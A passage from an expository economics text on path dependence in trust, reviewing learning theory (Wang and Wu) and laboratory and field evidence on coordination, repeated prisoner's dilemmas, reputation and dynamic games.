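As ξ shrinks towards zero, the players spend almost all rounds close to an equilibrium that maximises the lowest f(V) among them. The worst-off player is the most likely to upset the current arrangement, so arrangements that treat this player well last longest. If f is the same for everybody, an equilibrium that gives two players 4 each is selected over one that gives them 6 and 3. A designer can favour one player by giving that player a lower f, which makes the player experiment more often.

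In the shared-trust example, if trust starts at 0.6, each partner gets 2.24 in a cooperative equilibrium and 1.79 in one without cooperation. With f(V) = V and ξ = 0.001, each partner gives up a correct belief about 22 times as often in the equilibrium without cooperation. If the theorem's conditions hold, learning on a fine grid of trust levels would eventually favour cooperation. But if every round started with trust at 0.3, each partner would get about 0.90 in every equilibrium, so learning could not favour cooperation.

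Wang and Wu also consider players who condition their actions on the last few public signals. If the other settings stay the same, a longer memory never lowers the selected minimum f(V), because every outcome available with a shorter memory remains available. For example, players who remember six signals can ignore the oldest and behave like players who remember five.

Wang and Wu apply this to Cournot competition, in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Suppose two firms have no costs and the price is 12 minus their total output. Producing 4 each is the one-period equilibrium and earns each firm 16. Producing 3 each earns each firm 18, but a firm that cheats by producing 4 can make 20. The proof uses a strategy that returns to the one-period equilibrium for a few periods after any suspicious signal. One such period costs a cheat 2, but that loss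 comes later, so after discounting it is smaller than the immediate gain of 2. Two periods are enough if the firms are patient and the signals accurate.

They prove that, under such conditions and with suitable learning settings, the least profitable firm in every stochastically stable outcome earns more than the least profitable firm would in the one-period equilibrium. Identical firms can earn profits arbitrarily close to the highest they could earn by producing equal amounts. Permanent competition is still an equilibrium, but the learning process leads firms away from it.

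The proof relies on strong assumptions. Players must be able to get from any state to any other, which excludes a partnership that can dissolve for good. In the games with limited memory, restarting meets this requirement. The signals must let players tell the others' strategies apart, and the tests must go wrong much less often than players experiment. Whatever the others believe, each player must also have some possible belief that would lead them to act surprisingly enough that everybody's beliefs fail the test.

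Wang and Wu acknowledge that their method requires players to know the rules of the game and to coordinate their rounds and restarts. It also becomes unwieldy as memory grows, since ten signals and a memory of five periods already make 100,000 histories. The restarts matter most for path dependence because they let partners try a bad strategy, lose all their trust and begin the next round at the original level. Real partners would have to continue from whatever trust they had left.

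## What experiments and field data show about starting points

A gap in trust between two groups can last because each group has settled at its own level (path dependence) or because the gap is closing slowly (persistence). Researchers have to follow the gap over time to tell which is happening.

In the S-shaped example, groups that start at 0.49 and 0.51, on either side of the threshold, end up 0.7 apart. This could not happen if the process shrank every gap between groups.

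A gap that has not closed is, by itself, weak evidence of multiple long-run equilibria. If a gap shrinks by only 1 per cent per period, 86 per cent of it remains after 15 periods, which is as long as many laboratory experiments last. A small early difference that grows would be more convincing, as would a temporary shock whose effect is no longer fading long after the shock has ended.

A third kind of evidence is a set of similar cases that cluster at two levels, with few in between. But it is hard to know that the cases are similar. If half of the groups in an experiment happened to be made up of cautious people, those groups could start low and stay low even if history had no influence. Researchers can rule this out by assigning the starting point, or the shock, at random.

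### Seven people and a dividing line

Van Huyck, Cook and Battalio (1997), in *Adaptive behavior and coordination failure*, tested whether groups that started on opposite sides of a predicted dividing line would move apart. According to Crawford's *Overview of Behavioral Game Theory* (2015), ten groups of seven people each played 15 rounds. In every round, each person privately chose an effort from 1 to 14 and was paid based on that effort and the group's median. Everyone learned the median before the next round.

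The payoff table put the dividing line between medians of 7 and 8. The best reply was an effort below the median if the median was 7 or less, and above it if the median was 8 or more. Groups that began on the low side therefore had a reason to drift down, and those on the high side had a reason to drift up. The drift could stop when everyone chose 3 or when everyone chose 12, though everyone earned more at 12.

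Five groups happened to start with a median of 7 or less, and all ended close to 3. The five that started at 8 or more all ended close to 12. If the final level were unrelated to the first median, the chance of such a perfect match would be 1 in 252.

Slow persistence cannot easily explain this result, because it would pull the groups together. Instead, groups that started one step apart, on opposite sides of the dividing line, ended about nine steps apart. Where each group ended, no player could gain by changing only their own effort, so there is little reason to think the groups would have converged with more rounds.

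The first medians were not assigned at random, so some groups may have had more unusually optimistic people. That could help explain which side a group started on. Differences in optimism would not explain why the groups then left their starting points and gathered near 3 and 12, but the payoff table does.

The game had no trust stock, and the payoff table was the same in every round. Players carried over only their memory of the last median, so the experiment is about expectations settling on one of two equilibria. According to Crawford, almost any plausible model in which people adjust towards higher payoffs would predict the same paths. The experiment is therefore good evidence that early accidents matter, but weak evidence about how people learn.

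Earlier experiments by Van Huyck, Battalio and Richard Beil, which Crawford also reviews, show that the starting point does not always determine the outcome. Participants chose among seven effort levels, and their pay depended on the median or minimum effort in a group or pair. First choices were similar across the five main versions of the game, but effort ended at very different levels. Large groups did worse than small ones, and groups did worse when a few low choices were enough to reduce everyone's pay.

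When participants changed partners every round, they showed no trend towards the most efficient outcome, but 12 of the 14 fixed pairs reached it. A person with a lasting partner can choose a high effort at a loss in one round to raise the partner's choice in the next, while a person who will meet a stranger next round gains nothing from this. The single-round game had the same equilibria in both settings, so a lasting relationship made it easier to escape a poor start.

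### How much confidence cooperation requires

In repeated prisoner's dilemmas, the relevant starting point is what players believe about their partner. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices in 32 versions of the game. After each round, the game continued with a known probability, which plays the role of the discount factor δ. Participants played many games, usually with a new partner each time.

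To compare the versions, Dal Bó and Fréchette rescale the payoffs as Clark and colleagues do, so that mutual cooperation pays 1, a lone defector gets 1 + g and a lone cooperator gets −ℓ. Suppose a player thinks that the partner will use grim trigger with probability x and will otherwise always defect. Grim trigger is then worth x/(1 − δ) − (1 − x)ℓ to the player, and always defecting is worth x(1 + g). The two are equal when

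x = (1 − δ)ℓ/(1 − (1 − δ)(1 + g − ℓ)).

Dal Bó and Fréchette call this number the size of the basin of attraction of always defecting. A player whose confidence in the partner is below this number does better by defecting. The basin here is a range of beliefs about a partner, while in the trust-stock examples it was a range of trust levels.

The measure explains results that the usual equilibrium condition does not. That condition depends on g and δ but not on ℓ. With δ = 0.75, g = 1 and ℓ = 8, cooperation is an equilibrium, but a player needs to be 80 per cent sure that the partner will cooperate, and cooperation was very low. With δ = 0.875 and both g and ℓ at one third, a player needs to be only 5 per cent sure, and 86 per cent of participants cooperated in the first round of their seventh game.

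On average across the versions, 14 per cent of participants cooperated in the first round of the seventh game where cooperation was not an equilibrium, and 49 per cent where it was. The rate was 56 per cent where cooperation was an equilibrium and a player who thought the partner equally likely to use either strategy would choose to cooperate. Cooperation still varied widely among these favourable versions. With δ = 0.875, g = 0.5 and ℓ = 3.5, for example, cooperating is the better choice for a player who is at least 35 per cent confident that the partner will use the cooperative strategy, but only about a third of participants cooperated.

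The prisoner's dilemma in Wolitzky's slides has g = ℓ = 0.5 after rescaling. Dal Bó and Fréchette used their data to predict first-round cooperation in a game with these values.

| Chance that the game continues | Confidence needed to cooperate | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.105 | Cooperation never pays | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 0.895 | 6% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

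The length of the game hardly affects cooperation at the start. As players gain experience, cooperation becomes rare in games where they do not benefit from it and common in games where it requires little confidence that the other player will cooperate. In both of these extreme cases, the initial level of cooperation is a misleading guide to later behaviour, which depends largely on the payoffs.

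The middle row is the most interesting for path dependence because the game lies on the dividing line. An average of 50 per cent could mean that about half of the people cooperate in every session, or that nearly everyone cooperates in some sessions and nearly everyone defects in others. Only the second pattern would suggest two long-run levels, and the average across sessions doesn't show which pattern occurred.

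Dal Bó and Fréchette find that luck affects later choices. Participants are 12 percentage points more likely to cooperate at the start of a game if their previous partner cooperated in the first round. They are 6 points more likely to do so if their previous game lasted 15 rounds instead of five. Dal Bó and Fréchette suggest that people whose beliefs begin near the dividing line could end up behaving very differently because of such experiences.

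An effect of 12 points would normally fade. If everyone in a session became 10 points more likely to cooperate in one game, this channel alone would raise cooperation in the next game by only about 1.2 points. But the estimate is an average over many games and includes only the most recent partner's influence. The effect could be much stronger near the dividing line, where a small change in confidence changes the best reply.

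Within a single game, the effect of an early defection depends on the partners' strategies. Dal Bó and Fréchette asked participants in a 2015 experiment to specify their strategies. In one version with δ = 0.75, 35 per cent chose grim trigger and 30 per cent chose tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the partner's last move). With grim trigger, one accidental defection would end cooperation for the rest of the game, whereas a tit-for-tat player cooperates again once the partner does. The effect of one bad round could therefore be permanent for some pairs and temporary for others.

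Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) find that the belief measure also accounts for an important part of the effect of payoffs and game length on initial cooperation when players know exactly when the game will end.

### Assigning trust at random

In the experiments described so far, participants brought their own expectations. In *The Causal Effect of Trust* (2018), Bartling, Fehr and colleagues randomly varied those expectations and checked how long the difference lasted.

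In each market, seven buyers and ten sellers traded for 15 periods. A buyer offered a price between 1 and 100 and had to pay it whatever the seller delivered. The seller then chose a quality between 1 and 9. Higher quality was better for the buyer and more expensive for the seller. Buyers saw only a noisy signal of quality, but they could identify sellers and make repeated offers to the same one.

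Before trading, buyers saw an example of how real people had played earlier. In the high-trust version, sellers had responded to higher prices with higher quality. In the low-trust version, they had chosen fairly low quality whatever the price. A check confirmed that the examples changed what buyers expected.

Both expectations were self-confirming. Buyers who had seen the encouraging example paid high prices and received high quality until the last few periods, while those who had seen the discouraging one paid low prices and received low quality throughout.

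Bartling and colleagues explain this with a model in which some sellers are selfish and others respond to a generous offer with high quality. In one equilibrium, buyers start with high prices and keep paying them to sellers whose signals are good. In the other, buyers offer low prices and every seller delivers low quality. Distrust then lasts because buyers can't learn from the signals which sellers would have been generous, much as customers in several reputation models stop learning about a seller they distrust.

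They tested the explanation by changing the rules so that only the low-trust equilibrium remained.

| Rules | Equilibria in the model | Effect of the encouraging example |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers can return to the same seller | High trust and low trust | Lasts through the experiment, apart from the final periods |
| Buyers cannot return to the same seller | Low trust only | High prices at first, then a decline |
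| Buyers cannot return, and price and quality are chosen at the same time | Low trust only | None, even at the start |

This comparison comes close to the ideal test. Random assignment rules out that trusting people formed their own groups. The second row shows how an initial mistake about other people fades when nothing supports it. Prices there fell within the same number of periods that the difference in the first row lasted, so a slow correction of beliefs is unlikely to explain the first result.

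The third row helps explain the second. When sellers choose quality without knowing the price, a high price cannot encourage them, whatever the buyer thinks of their character. Buyers therefore had no reason to act on the example and offered low prices from the start. Trust affected trade only when a high price could plausibly influence the seller.

The experiment changed only expectations, so it supports the existence of several equilibria but does not test for several long-run levels within one equilibrium. A convincing example was enough to start a good relationship in this market, but it would not be enough for partners trapped on a path to a low long-run level.

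Bartling, Fehr and colleagues later varied trust and contract enforcement separately in *The Complementarity Between Trust and Contract Enforcement* (2025). Trust sometimes mattered more when enforcement was strong, which they again attribute to the choice between equilibria. Initial distrust can still do harm under better institutions, because those institutions may create a good equilibrium that distrustful people fail to reach.

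### Taking reputation away

Another way to look for lasting effects is to give people a reason to be trustworthy and then remove it. *Repetition and Reputation* (Bohnet and Huck, 2004) did this with 312 participants, who kept the role of buyer or seller for 20 rounds. If the buyer declined to trade, the buyer got 50 cents and the seller got 10. If the buyer traded, an honest seller gave the buyer 80 cents and kept 40, while a dishonest one gave the buyer 30 and kept 90.

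In the first ten rounds, some pairs stayed together. Other participants met a new person each round, and in one version buyers could see their new seller's past conduct. In the last ten rounds, everyone met strangers, with no record of past conduct. All participants knew about the change in advance.

| First ten rounds | Buyers who trusted, first ten rounds | Buyers who trusted, last ten | Sellers who were honest, first ten rounds | Sellers who were honest, last ten |
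|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, no record | 32% | 23% | 30% | 18% |
| Strangers with a record | 43% | 19% | 55% | 18% |
| Fixed partners | 59% | 32% | 61% | 28% |

The honesty rates count only sellers whom a buyer had trusted. With these payoffs, a buyer gains on average from trusting only if at least 40 per cent of sellers are honest. Records and fixed partners raised honesty above that level, but after the change honesty was below it in every group.

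Public records had no visible benefit once they were gone. Former partners seemed slightly more trusting and honest than the others, but the evidence is weak. Their differences from people who had always met strangers could easily be due to chance (p = 0.22 for trust and 0.12 for honesty). Their differences from people who had used records were clearer (p = 0.03 for trust and 0.09 for honesty).

Bohnet and Huck conclude that working with a fixed partner makes sellers more trustworthy in the long run. Their long run is ten rounds, however, and trust was falling in every group, by about three percentage points per round among people who had always met strangers. Bartling and colleagues point out that the effect seems to be wearing off. In theory, this is expected, because trade with strangers has only one equilibrium for people who care only about money, and it involves no trust. Any remaining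 difference would be persistence, unless working with a fixed partner had permanently changed what sellers cared about.

In *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, Kuwabara found a more favourable effect in a web experiment that simulated an online market. Reputation systems could reinforce people's general trust and trustworthiness, while contract enforcement did not. The two sets of results disagree about whether public records have a lasting effect, and neither suggests that a temporary reputation system can move a market permanently to a higher level.

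Bohnet and Huck also found that buyers who had recently met honest sellers were more willing to trust in the next round, but sellers did not become more honest after buyers had trusted them. Models with two long-run levels of trust usually need feedback in both directions, and this experiment found it only from sellers' honesty to buyers' trust.

### A game whose state changes

Most of these experiments repeat the same game every period. Vespa and Wilson (2019), in *Experimenting with the transition rule in dynamic games*, instead had 252 students play a prisoner's dilemma with two states. In the low state, each player earned 100 cents from mutual cooperation and 60 from mutual defection. In the high state, these payoffs were 180 and 150 cents. After each period, there was a 75 per cent chance of another.

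In one version, the players' choices determined the state. Every pair began in the low state and moved to the high state if both cooperated. Once in the high state, a pair returned to the low one only if both defected. This resembles a trust stock with two levels. In a second version, the state after the first period was random, and in a third it was random at the start and then stayed the same.

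Vespa and Wilson also varied the temptation to defect in the high state. In the difficult version, a lone defector gained 50 cents more than in the easy one, and the cooperating partner lost 50 cents more. With these payoffs, full cooperation was an equilibrium only if the players controlled the state, because a defector then risked losing the better state as well as the partner's cooperation.

These are the shares of cooperative choices in the last five of 15 games:

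| What determines the state | Easy version | Difficult version |
|---|---|---|
| The players' choices | 63% | 61% |
| Chance, in every period | 56% | 38% |
| Chance, once at the start | 60% | 35% |

The extra temptation greatly reduced cooperation when the state was random but made almost no difference when the players controlled it. People evidently understood that their actions today could affect the game they would play tomorrow, an understanding that is essential to every trust-stock model.

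Participants did not behave as the Markov versions of these models assume. In all six versions of the game, the only Markov perfect equilibrium is for everybody to always defect, yet some participants cooperated. They also reacted to what their partner had done, even when the state was the same. In the easy version with player control, participants who had cooperated in the first two periods cooperated in the third 96 per cent of the time if their partner had just cooperated and 24 per cent of the time if not, although the game was still in the high state in both cases.

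Always defecting matched an average of 48 per cent of choices across the six versions, no better than chance, while a strategy that cooperates until somebody breaks the pattern matched 81 per cent. Vespa and Wilson note that experiments with many possible states have often found behaviour close to Markov equilibria. People might pay more attention to the level of trust if there were ten or a hundred levels, but with two, their choices clearly depended on more than the current level.

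Past play could also damage cooperation in conditions where it would otherwise have worked. Among pairs in the difficult version who cooperated in the first period and were in the low state in the fifth, 79 per cent were still cooperating if the state had been fixed from the start, but only 43 per cent were if it had been changing at random. Defections in the high state apparently led partners to keep defecting after they returned to the low state.

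Experience with other partners had a similar effect. When the state was fixed at the start, games in the low state were identical in the easy and difficult versions. At first, participants cooperated about equally often in both. By the last five games, both partners cooperated in the first period in 55 per cent of low-state games in the easy version and 32 per cent in the difficult one.

The number of times each participant faced the high state was random, so Vespa and Wilson could measure the effect of that experience. Each additional high-state game among the first ten lowered a participant's later cooperation in the low state by about 6 percentage points. Random past events therefore changed behaviour even though they did not change the game. The experiment covered only five later games, so it cannot show whether this effect would have faded.

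Duffy and Fehr (2014) found no such spillover when participants switched between two other games, a prisoner's dilemma and a stag hunt. In a stag hunt, cooperating is the best reply to a partner who cooperates. Good results in the stag hunt did not lead to cooperation in a later prisoner's dilemma, and poor results in the prisoner's dilemma did not worsen results in a later stag hunt. They conclude that payoffs matter much more than precedent when players choose between equilibria in similar games.

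Differences between the experiments' designs may explain part of the disagreement. Vespa and Wilson's participants kept moving between easy and hard situations, so they had repeated opportunities to become wary. Duffy and Fehr's participants could treat the new game as a fresh start. Duffy and Fehr's result suggests that a good reputation in one setting does not necessarily determine what happens in another.

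When players controlled the state in Vespa and Wilson's experiment, every pair began in the low state, so the design doesn't compare pairs with different starting states. An experiment that randomly started similar pairs in the low or high state, and let them play much longer, could test directly whether the starting state had a lasting effect. To separate a trap from a poor choice of equilibrium, it would also need to vary the players' expectations without changing the state.

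### Trust in markets and countries

Outside the laboratory, researchers can rarely choose the starting point, but they can observe that a good reputation is valuable. Bohnet and Huck cite a 2003 experiment on eBay by Paul Resnick and colleagues, in which buyers paid 8.1 per cent more to a seller with an established good reputation. Such a premium gives sellers a reason to protect their record, as the reputation models assume.

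The premium that older sellers earn does not show that reputation has two long-run levels. If a careful newcomer can gradually earn the same premium, the older seller's advantage is lasting but not necessarily permanent. To show a trap, a researcher would have to find that similar sellers diverge after early bad luck, with the unlucky ones reducing their effort and never catching up. The researcher would also have to rule out that the unlucky sellers were less careful to begin with.

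Bartling and colleagues review survey research that links higher trust to greater willingness to invest, better credit markets, more international trade and higher income per person. Trust might help produce these outcomes, but prosperity might also make people more trusting, or good courts might lead to both trust and prosperity.

Economists have tried to solve this by finding something that affects the outcome only through trust. In a study of economic growth, Stephen Knack and Philip Keefer used ethnic and linguistic homogeneity and the share of law students in 1963. Bartling and colleagues object that ethnic homogeneity could influence growth directly. A large share of law students might also reflect weak contract enforcement, which could itself hold back growth.

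Yann Algan and Pierre Cahuc estimated how trust had changed in different countries from the trust that Americans seem to have inherited from ancestors who left those countries at different times. Changes in this inherited trust helped to explain changes in the countries' income. Looking at changes within each country removes the effect of national characteristics that never change. Bartling and colleagues reply that this method leaves open what caused trust to change, and improving institutions could have raised both trust and income.

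Even a convincing causal effect of this kind would not show that there are two long-run levels, because inheritance can make a gap in trust close very slowly. If each generation inherits 90 per cent of the difference in trust between two communities, and there are four generations in a century, about two thirds of the gap remains after one century and 19 per cent after four. A link between trust today and an event in the distant past, such as the slave trade in Africa, is therefore compatible with a single long-run level.

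Measuring the gap in trust between communities at several dates would help show whether it is still closing. If it shrinks by about a third every century, from 100 to 66 to 43, the effect of the past event is fading. If it falls from 100 to 66 and then stays there, the communities may have settled at different levels. A single measurement long after the event, which is common for trust in earlier centuries, fits both explanations. Regular surveys of trust are also recent, so most historical cases have data only for the last part of the path.

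Such comparisons are harder still because neighbouring places tend to resemble each other. If a study covers 200 districts in 20 regions, and districts in the same region are almost identical, it has only about 20 independent cases. A correlation of 0.3 between an old event and present trust would be more than four standard errors from zero with 200 independent cases, but only about 1.3 with 20. An apparent effect of the old event could therefore easily be a coincidence between two regional patterns.

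Clusters of high and low trust on a map are ambiguous for the same reason. The places might have started alike and settled at different levels, or they might differ in climate, laws or wealth. A temporary event that hit some communities and spared similar neighbours would be more informative, provided researchers could measure trust before it and several times afterwards. They would also need to check that the event had not permanently changed something else, such as population size or the quality of local government, since that could keep trust low even if only one long-run level were possible.
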